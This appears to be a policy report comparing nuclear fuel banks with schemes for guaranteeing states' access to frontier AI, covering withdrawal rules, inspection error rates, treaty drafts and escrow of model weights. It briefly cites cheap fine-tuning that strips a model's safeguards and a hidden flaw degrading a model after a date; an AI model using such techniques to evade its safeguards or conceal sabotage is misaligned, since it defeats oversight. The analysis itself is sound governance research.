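- The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its nuclear material to inspection.

The country then signs a supply agreement and, before the uranium leaves, pays the full cost of restocking the bank, even if the disruption has pushed prices up. It takes ownership of the uranium at the Ulba plant and is responsible for it from there on. It may use the uranium only as fuel for the power plant that lost its supply, and may not enrich it further or pass it on unless the IAEA agrees.

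The bank holds 90 tonnes, enough for the first load of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor or for three later refuellings. The IAEA says this could power a large city for three years. A country with six such reactors would use it up in about six months, and the world's roughly 440 reactors would use it up in two and a half days. But three years is probably long enough for a newcomer with one reactor to sign a contract with another enrichment company.

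The cylinders contain uranium hexafluoride, which a reactor can't burn. One factory has to convert it, and another has to make it into fuel assemblies that fit the reactor. Yudin points out that a bank of finished assemblies would be unrealistic because there are so many designs. A government that controls the only factory making the right assemblies could still stop a reactor, even if the bank released its uranium the same week.

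### The Russian, American and British schemes

Russia's reserve at Angarsk opened in December 2010, nine years before the IAEA's own bank had any uranium. It holds 120 tonnes, worth roughly $250 million when Russia and the IAEA signed the agreement in March 2010. Russia owns the stock and pays for its upkeep, but the IAEA's director general decides on its release. The buyer pays the market price, and the proceeds go towards refilling the reserve, according to the IAEA. In *From Theory to Reality*, Harvey puts the stock at two full reactor loads, but it would be about one and a third by the measure the IAEA uses for its own bank.

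Russia approved such transfers in advance and would deliver the uranium to the port of St Petersburg. This is a firmer promise than an ordinary export policy, because Russia would have to break an agreement with the IAEA to stop a delivery. But the uranium is in Siberia, and the IAEA cannot remove it against Russia's will.

In 2005 the United States offered to dilute 17 tonnes of surplus weapons uranium into reactor fuel for countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing. The resulting reserve became available in August 2011. Because Washington controls it, the reserve might help a customer cut off by Russia but would hardly help one cut off by the United States.

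Britain's guarantee took effect in March 2011. Once the IAEA certifies that a customer meets the conditions, the supplier government is legally bound to issue the export licence. Harvey concedes that no court could punish a government that refused anyway, but he argues that the guarantee would still discourage refusal, because a government that turned away a certified customer would appear to be acting for purely political reasons. His argument seems right but incomplete. In June 2026 the United States could justify restricting Anthropic's models on security grounds partly because no outside body had the job of checking the claim.

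| Scheme | What it provides | Who decides | What could still stop the fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank | 90 tonnes in Kazakhstan | IAEA director general | Trouble with transit, or an open question about inspections |
| Angarsk reserve | 120 tonnes in Russia | IAEA director general | Russia refusing to let it leave |
| American reserve | Diluted weapons uranium in the US | US government | A decision in Washington |
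| British guarantee | A promised export licence | IAEA certifies, the supplier government issues the licence | The supplier breaking its pledge |

### Why did many customers object?

Nearly all the proposals came from countries or companies that already sold nuclear fuel or hoped to. Many intended customers suspected that the sellers wanted to keep the technology to themselves. Yudin reports four main complaints: that the schemes infringed the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT, denied countries advanced technology under the guise of non-proliferation, would create a cartel of suppliers, and were unreliable. South Africa's energy minister warned of "another kind of cartel that would exclude full participation".

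In June 2009 several Board members blocked ElBaradei's request to move ahead with two of the fuel banks. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, objected again at the 2010 NPT conference. It rejected in principle any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear activities by calling them "sensitive".

The Board eventually approved both reserves. It passed Russia's in November 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions, and the IAEA's own a year later by 28 to 0, with 6 abstentions. None of the eight countries that had voted against Russia's plan voted for the IAEA's, which suggests that they had not changed their minds. According to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained on the second vote, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board.

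The opponents had also won a large concession. Some early versions of the idea required customers to give up enrichment, but the plan the Board approved says that members' rights, including the right to build up their own fuel production, "shall remain intact". A country can enrich uranium and still apply to the bank. The IAEA won the Board's approval by no longer requiring restraint in return for access. If the proposed AI agreements met the same resistance, they might end up offering access without requiring any restraint.

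Many people did not hear about the change. Ta Minh Tuan (2012), a Vietnamese researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that customers would have to renounce enrichment, then published a correction quoting the IAEA's text. He added that most of the people he had met at workshops on the subject in the developing world sincerely held the same mistaken belief. The mistake was partly understandable, because a March 2010 news report, *Russia, IAEA to sign deal on international nuclear fuel reserve bank*, said that Iran might get access to the Russian reserve if it gave up its enrichment plans or put them under full IAEA control.

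Ta thought the misunderstanding had a deeper cause. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in an agreement with the United States, and many people in Washington wanted every later agreement to do the same. In 2011 the main exporting countries also tightened their guidelines on enrichment technology. Customers had seen suppliers change the rules before, so they doubted that a written assurance would last. After correcting his mistake, Ta still wondered whether the IAEA could stay independent of its most powerful members.

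The release criteria partly support this doubt. The director general decides whether to release fuel, but a country is ineligible while the Board is considering an issue about its inspections. Harvey thinks this is safe enough, because a majority of the Board could dismiss a spurious accusation. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy head of the IAEA, called the Board "eminently political" and expected a powerful member that had denied a country fuel to lobby against the agency supplying it. The criteria probably protect customers with many allies on the Board, who need the bank less than customers with few.

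### Has any country drawn on a fuel bank?

There seems to be no public report of a withdrawal from any of the reserves. The IAEA's bank had 90 tonnes when it filled up in December 2019, and Al Bayan gave the same figure in May 2026. A country could in theory have taken some and paid to replace it, but a first withdrawal would have been big news in the nuclear industry.

A reserve can deter cut-offs even if it is never used, because a supplier has less to gain from stopping deliveries when the customer can get the same uranium elsewhere. The IAEA designed its bank for rare use. But it is hard to credit the banks with reducing interruptions, which were already rare before they opened. Writing in 2009, before any of the reserves existed, Yudin called interruptions historically rare and gave this as one reason why customers took so little interest in the proposals.

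The market explains the lack of use much better. Companies in several countries sell enrichment, and in 2015 they could produce more than reactors needed. Rauf estimated the market at more than 380 refuellings a year, while the IAEA's bank holds enough for three. The bank's criteria also require customers to try the market first. Before the Board had settled on those criteria, Yudin pointed out that a country that met every imaginable condition could most likely buy its uranium commercially. He therefore thought the conditions should be looser, to attract less virtuous countries.

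The customers of the 1970s would have gained little from such a bank. India would have been ineligible during the dispute over Tarapur because it kept some plants closed to inspectors. It is still ineligible, although it voted for the bank in 2010 and said it would like to take part as a supplier. West Germany and Japan might have met the inspection criteria when Canada stopped their deliveries, but they had other sellers, and their reactors would soon have used up the bank's fuel.

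Enriched uranium from France does the same job as enriched uranium from Russia. Frontier AI has no market in interchangeable products like this, so a reserve might matter more for AI than it has for uranium. But an AI reserve would go out of date, while the fuel bank's uranium is as useful as it was in 2019.

### Russian fuel since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the most serious test of the fuel trade since the 1970s. Russia cut off gas to several European customers in 2022 but kept selling nuclear fuel in Europe, and for years EU sanctions did not cover that fuel. The fuel banks probably weren't what deterred Russia from cutting off nuclear fuel too. The IAEA's stock was too small to replace Russian supplies to several countries, and the usual route for shipping it out of Kazakhstan runs through Russia. A simpler explanation is that Russia earns money and influence from nuclear exports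 over decades and would lose both if customers came to doubt its reliability. Susanto (2026), in *Atoms for ASEAN*, still ranks Russia as the world's leading nuclear exporter, with projects under way in countries including Bangladesh, Egypt, Hungary, India and Türkiye.

Some customers turned away from Russian fuel anyway. Ukraine's reactors are of Soviet design and once ran mostly on Russian fuel, but the American company Westinghouse had spent years developing fuel assemblies that fit them, so Ukraine could stop buying from Russia. In 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers until the end of 2027 for buyers who could find no substitute. Russia responded that November by limiting its sales to the United States. A fuel bank would not have helped either country much. Ukraine mainly needed assemblies, which the banks don't hold. The United States has nuclear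 weapons and has not opened all its nuclear material to inspection, so it doesn't meet the IAEA's criteria.

These events support the market explanation, but buyers coped because other companies had spare capacity or had prepared for years, and because the United States gave its own utilities time to adjust. A sudden, complete stop to Russian exports would have been much harder to absorb, since Russia has the world's largest enrichment industry. Nobody knows how the market would handle that, and the banks are far too small to help.

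### Do the banks persuade countries not to enrich?

Supplier states funded the banks mainly in the hope that fewer countries would build enrichment plants. Whether the banks achieved this is even harder to judge, because nobody can count the plants that countries might have built otherwise. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and contributed to the IAEA's bank, but it promised to give up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, before the IAEA's Board had approved the bank. It may have expected the bank to open soon, but American cooperation probably mattered more.

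The evidence from Southeast Asia is discouraging. In June 2026, six and a half years after the IAEA filled its bank, Susanto found that Indonesia and Vietnam still wanted to master the full fuel cycle, including enrichment. Both regard this as a legal right and a matter of sovereignty. Vietnam refused to accept a permanent ban on enrichment in its 2014 agreement with the United States, and could do so because Russia had already agreed to build it a reactor. Washington's recent willingness to consider enrichment by South Korea and Saudi Arabia gives other countries another reason to refuse such a ban. South Korea is a large reactor exporter and can already buy fuel abroad, yet Chew argues in *Securing the ROK Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that its lack of full control over its own fuel holds it back.

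Fear of a cut-off may have little to do with such ambitions. Susanto thinks some states want enrichment because it keeps open the option of building nuclear weapons. He cites a 2023 survey in which 62 percent of Indonesian respondents favoured a national nuclear weapons programme. Still, neither country has an enrichment plant, and officially claiming a right to enrich is much easier than building a plant. If they do build reactors and then buy their fuel abroad, the fuel banks might be a small part of the reason.

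Iran is a clearer failure, since it went on enriching after two fuel banks had opened. Iran can't use the banks anyway while the Board has its inspections under discussion. The bank in Kazakhstan may still help with Iran in a way its founders did not plan. In May 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that Kazakhstan was willing to store Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal. He pointed to the bank as a sign that the agency had a safe place for the uranium, according to Shorouk News' *وكالة الطاقة الذرية*. Al Bayan reports specialists' warnings that the bank has no legal authority to accept such material and would need a separate agreement, new buildings and more money.

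### Would a share in the plant work better?

Yudin thinks some countries want to own part of the business, help run it and share the profits, not just receive an assurance of supply. Russia's International Uranium Enrichment Centre offers them a limited version of this. In 2011 the Russian state company Rosatom held 80 percent of the shares, and a Kazakh and a Ukrainian company held 10 percent each. Shareholders get dividends and preferential treatment when they buy enrichment, but Russia keeps the technology secret and will always hold a majority.

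For a country afraid of being cut off, owning a share of a foreign enrichment plant is not obviously better than a good contract, as Iran found with Eurodif. A Ukrainian company invested in a plant in Russia, which later invaded Ukraine. Germany proposed to address this risk by placing a plant on territory administered by the IAEA. The host state could still seize the plant, but doing so would put it in open conflict with all the other owners and the agency. No state has built such a plant, perhaps because it would mean giving up land and setting up a regulator from nothing.

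Susanto nevertheless recommends shared plants for Southeast Asia, as a compromise between national enrichment, which he considers dangerous, and a ban, which Indonesia and Vietnam would reject. Each partner could watch the others, the region would have fewer sensitive sites, and one large plant would cost less than several small ones. Partners would also have more control over a plant in the region than a minority shareholder has over one in Siberia. But this seems unlikely to happen soon, because by his own account the region's network of nuclear regulators has no secretariat, carries out no inspections, and mostly runs workshops.

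## Can access be guaranteed and still be withdrawn from states that break the rules?

An agreement that gives states AI in return for restraint needs a way to withdraw access. Otherwise a state could sign, use the foreign models and secretly train a frontier model of its own. But with that power, a provider state could also falsely accuse an honest recipient of cheating and cut it off, which is what recipients fear. The nuclear fuel banks mostly avoided this problem by no longer asking customers to give up enrichment, but an AI agreement that traded access for restraint would still have it.

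Researchers have studied how to detect violations much more than how to respond to them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) excludes benefit-sharing, withdrawal and enforcement from its scope. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors and four included kill switches, but they assessed only the measures' technical feasibility. Researchers have paid less attention to who may use a kill switch and what evidence they would need.

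### Loss of access in the treaty drafts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually detailed draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task). The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but let people keep using existing AI. The draft suggests offering access to AI infrastructure as one way to attract members.

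Under this draft, a state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can order an inspection, and the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. A member may leave on 12 months' notice, but it must hand over or disable every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It would lose machines it had already paid for as well as future supplies.

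Other proposals give less detail. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that states that violate the NPT can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology, and suggests that the AI equivalents could be revoked chip licences, chips that deactivate themselves and trade restrictions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists withdrawing AI benefit-sharing as a possible response to violations, alongside sanctions, export controls and attacks, and says that ideally the threat alone would deter them.

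Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Robert Trager and others in which states certified as meeting international standards must restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified states. A state that lost its certificate would lose access to most suppliers at once. Even if it was decertified by mistake, it couldn't turn to a competitor, whereas India had France to replace the United States as supplier at Tarapur.

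Another approach is to build chips that reveal violations but cannot punish them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that such chips would give states no new coercive power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects states in such an agreement to retaliate in other ways, probably including by ending their own compliance. This approach would protect the chips a recipient already has, but it would do little for a recipient that relies on an API, because the provider state's obvious way to stop complying is to cut off the recipient's access.

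### Who decides that a state has broken the rules?

The provider state can act fastest, and its companies have the records of how a recipient used their models. But it also gains the most from a finding that the recipient broke the rules, because that releases it from its promise. Sometimes a state can leave an agreement without such a finding. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions while IAEA reports still showed Iran complying. The main US complaint was that the deal demanded too little. A recipient therefore needs to read the clause on leaving the agreement as carefully as the clause on breaches.

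A board of member states makes it harder for one government to punish an innocent state, but the members may vote with their allies. If the board needs consensus, a single member can also stop it from working. The commission that handled disputes under New START, the American-Russian nuclear arms treaty, worked by consensus, and by January 2023 Russia had not met for a session since October 2021. Scher and colleagues' Council has the same weakness, since the United States and China could each block a finding against itself or a friendly state. The rule also gives an innocent state some protection, because an accuser would have to convince both rivals.

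That protection has a large gap, however. The draft lets any member take protective actions on credible evidence, and the Council reviews those actions afterwards. If the United States or China had acted wrongly, it could veto the finding against it.

Boards can sometimes impose measured penalties. After Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, members of the chemical weapons treaty suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges under it.

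Technical inspectors have less reason to favour a government, but they depend on governments for evidence. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the inspectorate relies heavily on members' intelligence services, and the Council appoints and can dismiss its head. A powerful state could influence such a body by choosing which intelligence to share. Even honest inspectors will make more mistakes if banned training comes to need fewer chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100 chips), but smaller ones are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

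Inspectors may also find a real violation and blame the wrong party, since a company can break the rules without its government's knowledge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a government's failure to report a violation on its territory could be a sign of complicity. This seems hard on poorer states, whose regulators may not have noticed the violation.

An arbitral panel probably gives the accused the fairest hearing, especially if each side chooses one member and a neutral person chairs it. But it is slow, and the accuser may refuse to show it secret intelligence. Arbitrators might also favour a provider state that appears in many disputes and could appoint them again. A panel is better suited to ruling afterwards on whether a cut-off was justified and what the provider owes.

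It would make sense to divide the work, so that inspectors establish the facts, a board has to approve any suspension, and a panel hears appeals. However, each extra step also gives more time to a state that really is breaking the rules.

### How often would inspectors accuse an innocent state?

Suppose 20 recipient states each have a 1 percent chance of breaking the agreement in a given year. Inspectors check every state once a year, catch 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flag 5 percent of the states that comply. These rates are only illustrative. On average, 0.2 states break the agreement each year and inspectors catch 0.18, while the 19.8 states that comply produce 0.99 false alarms. About 85 percent of the alarms are therefore false (0.99 / 1.17).

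An honest state has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years (1 − 0.95^10). If every alarm led to a cut-off, no recipient in the earlier example should sign, because even the one with a weak programme could accept at most a 36 percent risk of being cut off.

Now suppose a second team, just as accurate, examines every flagged state, and a state loses access only if both teams find a breach.

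| | One check | Two independent checks | Two checks with half their errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms per year | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| False alarms per year | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 85% | 23% | 76% |
| Share of breaches missed | 10% | 19% | 19% |

With two independent checks, an honest state's risk of being cut off over ten years falls to about 2.5 percent, which every recipient in the earlier example could accept, but nearly twice as many breaches go unpunished.

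The last column assumes that the second team isn't fully independent. Half the false alarms come from something both teams rely on, such as a misleading satellite image, and the second team always repeats those mistakes, so most of the benefit of having a second team disappears. Independence would be hard to achieve in an AI agreement, because both teams might depend on American intelligence or on the same provider's records.

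Arms controllers use the same idea. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes checking satellites for nuclear warheads, then inspecting any suspicious ones more closely. The first check wrongly flags one harmless satellite in 1,000. At that rate, a single check in the AI example would produce false alarms only about 10 percent of the time. But nuclear material gives off a distinctive physical signal, whereas a banned training run uses the same chips as a permitted one.

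As states cheat less, a larger share of alarms are false. If the agreement reduces each state's yearly chance of cheating to 0.2 percent, about 97 percent of alarms from a single check will be false.

After one check there are 5.5 false alarms for every true one, so immediate suspension makes sense only if leaving a cheat with access does more than 5.5 times as much harm as suspending an honest state. After two independent checks, suspension makes sense if leaving a cheat with access does more than about a third as much harm as suspending an honest state. This supports the escalation in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which starts with requests for clarification, then moves to focused investigations and more intrusive checks, and finally to temporary pauses of computing clusters or partial penalties.

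The example assumes that everyone is honest, but a state that wants to escape an agreement can deliberately make a false accusation. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, alleging American non-compliance. Wasil and colleagues report that President Putin's main stated reason was Western support for Ukraine. More accurate inspections would not have settled that dispute.

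### Penalties short of a complete cut-off

A complete cut-off may also make a state that breaks the rules harder to monitor. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and models that nobody monitors. Some of his evidence is about companies. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. Governments differ from employees, but a government that was cut off would have an even stronger reason to look elsewhere.

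One remedy is a floor of access that the provider may never withdraw, perhaps an older model for hospitals and public services. In the earlier example, a state with a serious programme would lose *S* = 16 through disruption and rebuilding if it were cut off, and it could accept a 20 percent risk. If a floor reduced *S* to 8, the state could accept 33 percent (4/12). But the floor would also protect states that cheat. The total loss from a cut-off would fall from 20 to 12, and with two checks that catch 81 percent of breaches, the expected penalty would fall from about 16 to about 10. That would no longer deter a state that stood to gain 12 by cheating. The floor should therefore cover the access whose loss would hurt the population most and exclude the access that would most help the government build a rival system.

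Notice periods also reduce *S*, because the recipient can move its services before access ends. But they let a state that broke the rules keep using the model for months. This may be tolerable if the breach was a late declaration or an unregistered data centre, but it is hardly tolerable if the state is using the model to attack someone. An agreement could require long notice for most breaches and none for attacks, provided that someone other than the provider state decides whether a breach counts as an attack.

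The provider could instead keep supplying current models and withhold new ones. A wrongly accused state would lose little in the first weeks, and the provider could easily reverse the penalty. The pressure would grow as the old models fell behind. In 2026 this would have happened quickly, since Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 in less than three months. But the penalty depends on models continuing to improve. Under a treaty like Scher and colleagues', which aims to stop models from becoming more capable, the provider might have hardly anything new to withhold.

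Compensation would make a provider state think harder before acting on weak evidence. It could also work as insurance. The state in the example loses 20 if it is wrongly cut off. Fair insurance against that loss over ten years would cost about 8 if a single check were enough to cut the state off, and 0.5 if two independent checks had to agree. Since the access is worth only 10, insurance is affordable only if the inspections are good.

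The payer would have to set the money aside in advance, where it couldn't take it back, because a government is unlikely to pay a customer it has just cut off. Money also wouldn't keep a hospital running after it lost its software. Scher and colleagues' draft allows penalties for wrongful protective actions, but it doesn't list payment to the victim as one of them.

### When the model itself is dangerous

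Sometimes a provider has to withdraw a model because it is unsafe, even though no recipient has done anything wrong. Safety was the alleged reason for the order of June 2026. No sensible guarantee would forbid such a withdrawal, but it is hard to stop a provider state from using safety as a pretext.

A useful rule would require emergency withdrawals to apply to users at home as well as abroad. A government is less likely to invent a danger if its own companies lose the model too. The rule isn't foolproof, because the government might keep the model for its own agencies or have a better one ready.

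A time limit would also help. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the inspectorate can tighten some rules immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. An access agreement could treat withdrawals the same way. But a 30-day limit would be too long on its own. Fable came back after 19 days, so no outside body would have had to review the order. The draft's five-day deadline for explanations would have been more useful, because it would have required an answer by 17 June.

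Someone must then decide whether the model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues would give national AI safety institutes that authority, and governments would have to pause development of any model an institute judged to pose an unacceptable risk. They also report a disagreement about the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that a model is safe. Righetti looks for tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, and points out that a model that can answer biology questions can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon.

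Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a provider state that insisted on proof of safety could switch off a model already in use and keep it off indefinitely. If the state had to prove danger before suspending a model, it might act too late. It seems reasonable to let it suspend a model on suspicion for a few days, and to require evidence of danger to extend the suspension.

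The provider may not need to withdraw the whole model. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by retraining it on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through the retraining service OpenAI offers customers. A provider that discovered such a weakness could switch off the retraining service and leave ordinary use running. If it had to withdraw the model, it could offer the previous version, as long as the agreement required it to keep that version available.

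Access can be withdrawn only while the provider controls the model. A state that has the weights would have to delete them, and inspectors could hardly confirm that no copy remained. A provider state that wants to be able to withdraw access in an emergency therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse recipients the weights, the form of access that is hardest to take away.

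## Could a copy of a model held in escrow guarantee access?

In *escrow*, a third party holds an asset and must release it when stated conditions are met. Companies that depend on specialist software often worry that the seller will go out of business. They can ask it to deposit the source code with a neutral escrow agent, who must give them the code if the seller goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. They can then pay other programmers to maintain it. An agent could hold a model's weights on the same terms. The provider would keep control of the model in normal times, and a recipient state could run its own copy after a cut-off.

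A political cut-off is a harder case than a bankruptcy, though. A bankrupt seller has little reason to stop the agent from releasing the code, but the government behind a cut-off may be trying to prevent its release.

### Microsoft's promise to Europe

In April 2025, Microsoft promised its European customers a form of software escrow. It would store back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if Microsoft were "required by a court to suspend services". It also promised to contest in court any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with the European Commission and national governments.

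The court condition is narrow. The sanctions, export controls and company decisions behind recent cut-offs, and the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, all took effect without a court ruling. Perhaps Microsoft expected to challenge any such order and let the partners step in only if it lost. That could take months, and Microsoft did not promise to keep the service running in the meantime.

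In the announcement, Microsoft did not say who would guard the repository, who would decide when the condition was met, or how often the code would be updated. It also did not explain where the partners would find enough machines and engineers to replace one of the world's largest cloud companies.

The promise covers Microsoft's own code, so it would not have restored access to the models that Anthropic switched off in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses using those models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time, because the duty to comply applied to the company that supplied the model.

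It is unclear whether the Swiss store exists yet. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) still described it in the future tense. That April, two of the company's executives reviewed its European commitments in *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026). They did not mention the store, but they reported that the promise to go to court is now in contracts with governments.

A related plan from Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, has got further. Delos offers the German public sector a cloud that runs Microsoft's software in German data centres with German staff. In November 2025 it signed an agreement with Microsoft to keep services running for customers if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud services in Europe, according to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025). The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which often records intentions more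 than enforceable duties, but TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* reports that Delos has gained the legal right to use the Microsoft code it needs in an emergency. The agreement also applies if a foreign government restricts service to specific European customers, so it might help a single institution under sanctions.

Delos has engineers and data centres, without which the right to use the code would be of little use, but it is unclear how many stranded customers it could take in. Arvato Systems, an IT company involved in Delos, was cautious about a parallel alliance between Delos and its French counterpart, Bleu. It thought nobody could assess the alliance's value until the partners settled how to organise it.

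### Building an escrow for model weights

A few published proposals resemble an escrow for weights. Belfield suggests that allied states train a frontier model together and, if their systems are secure enough, transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could adapt the model and sell API access to it. Those copies would be for everyday use, not held in reserve for emergencies. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use escrow for a different purpose. The United States would deposit money, assets or computing power with a third party and forfeit them if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The forfeit would punish a broken promise but would not replace a service that a recipient had lost.

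The scheme described next is a construction from these ideas and ordinary software escrow, and not anyone's published plan.

The provider would deposit the model's weights, the software that runs them, the filters and instructions used with the model, and the manuals. A recipient that hoped to improve the model later would also want the training software.

The agent then has to check that the deposit is the model in current use, since a reluctant provider could hand over an older or weaker one. Inspectors could load it onto machines with no outside connection, ask it several thousand undisclosed questions, and compare its score with the public service's. This test would probably catch an old model, but it could easily miss a deliberate flaw, such as training that makes the model give worse answers after a certain date, because nobody has a reliable way to find such flaws in the weights.

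The inspectors should encrypt the file in the same room, so that nobody can swap it after the test. They would also record a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters even one number. Copies of the encrypted file could go to several countries, including the recipient's own. Delivery would then be much easier than it is for a fuel bank, which has to ship heavy cylinders across borders. The recipient would already have the file and would need only the key, which at 256 bits is short enough to read out over the telephone.

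Outsiders should be able to check whether the release conditions have been met. For example, the agent might release the key if the service has been unavailable in the recipient's territory for ten days and no independent panel has found the recipient in breach. Under that rule, the agent could have released a copy of Fable 5 on 22 June 2026, nine days before Anthropic began restoring it. A rule about outages alone would not cover a provider that keeps the service running but makes it worse.

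The two sides would disagree about how long the wait should be, because inspectors could not confirm afterwards that the recipient had deleted its copy. As a compromise, the agent could release an older, less sensitive model within days and the newest one only after a month or two. If the provider had withdrawn the newest model because it was unsafe, the agent could release only the older one.

The recipient would also need enough computing power, under its own control, to run the model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. A national service would have to run many copies at once. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for running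 models in government and critical services costs from tens of millions of dollars to the low hundreds of millions. Testing and skilled staff would cost tens of millions more each year.

A state could run open-weight models on these machines while it waited, so the machines would not sit idle and its engineers would stay in practice.

### Dividing the key among several holders

If a single agent held the key, the provider state would have only one agent to intimidate, and a thief would have only one to rob. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several people, now called *threshold secret sharing*. Any *k* of the *n* holders can combine their shares to recover the secret, but fewer than *k* learn nothing about it.

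The simplest useful case is *k* = 2. Suppose the secret is 7. The person dividing it chooses a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. One holder gets the point (1, 10), another gets (2, 13) and a third gets (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One holder alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. For larger thresholds, the line becomes a curve,

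*y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*^(*k*−1),

where *s* is the secret and the other coefficients are random. It takes *k* points to fix this curve. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives no hint of the secret. The holders would divide only the key, since the encrypted weights can stay in ordinary storage.

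If a release needs *k* of *n* holders, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it by refusing to take part. With nine holders and a threshold of five, any five can release the model or block its release. With a threshold of three, any three can release it, but blocking takes seven.

The following calculation uses invented figures to illustrate this choice. It treats the holders as independent of one another and assumes that each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly refusing a justified request and a 5 percent chance of giving up its share when it shouldn't, whether through theft, bribery or sympathy with the recipient.

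| Holders needed to release | Holders needed to block | Chance that a justified release fails | Chance of a wrongful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 2.0% | 0.003% |
| 4 of 9 | 6 | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 3 of 9 | 7 | 0.03% | 0.8% |

Lowering the threshold from five to three makes an unjust refusal about 60 times less likely and a leak about 250 times more likely. The right choice depends on the model, because a leaked year-old translation model would do little harm, while the newest model for finding security flaws could do a great deal. The parties might therefore set the threshold at five for a new deposit and lower it to three as the model ages.

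Real holders would not be independent. Suppose four of the nine are close allies of the provider state and always refuse together. With a threshold of five, all of the other five must agree, and at the same 20 percent rate a justified release would fail 67 percent of the time. With a threshold of three, it would fail about 6 percent of the time. But the recipient's friends could form a bloc too, and any three of them could then release the model without good reason. The holders must judge whether the conditions have been met, because the mathematics cannot establish that, so the parties would probably argue more about who the holders are than about the threshold.

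### How quickly would the deposit go out of date?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capability index. In its data of September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a deposit that the provider refreshes every six months would be up to about 7 points behind when a cut-off begins. A provider state that planned the cut-off could time it for just before a refresh. The gap would keep growing for as long as the cut-off lasted.

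| Time between refreshes | Largest gap when the cut-off begins | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 point | 8 points | 15 points |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 10.5 points | 17.5 points |
| 6 months | 7 points | 14 points | 21 points |

The models of 2026 roughly fit this estimate. The highest score was 155 on 1 January, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and 162.5 at the end of June, from Fable 5. A gap of 21 points is slightly larger than the gap between Fable 5 and o1, which OpenAI had released a year and a half earlier.

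Open-weight models cast doubt on whether the deposit is worth the trouble. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI, though at the long-run rate of progress 8 points would be nearly seven months. Free models would therefore overtake a deposited frontier model within four to seven months. A state cut off at the end of a six-month deposit cycle might find that the model in escrow is no better than one it could have downloaded.

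Escrow is more useful where open-weight models lag further behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that they trail by six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills. Escrow would also be more useful if open-weight models became hard to get. Woodward and Rogoyski recount reports from July 2026 that the United States was considering restricting Chinese open-weight models. They advise states to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the means to run them, because a download site can close.

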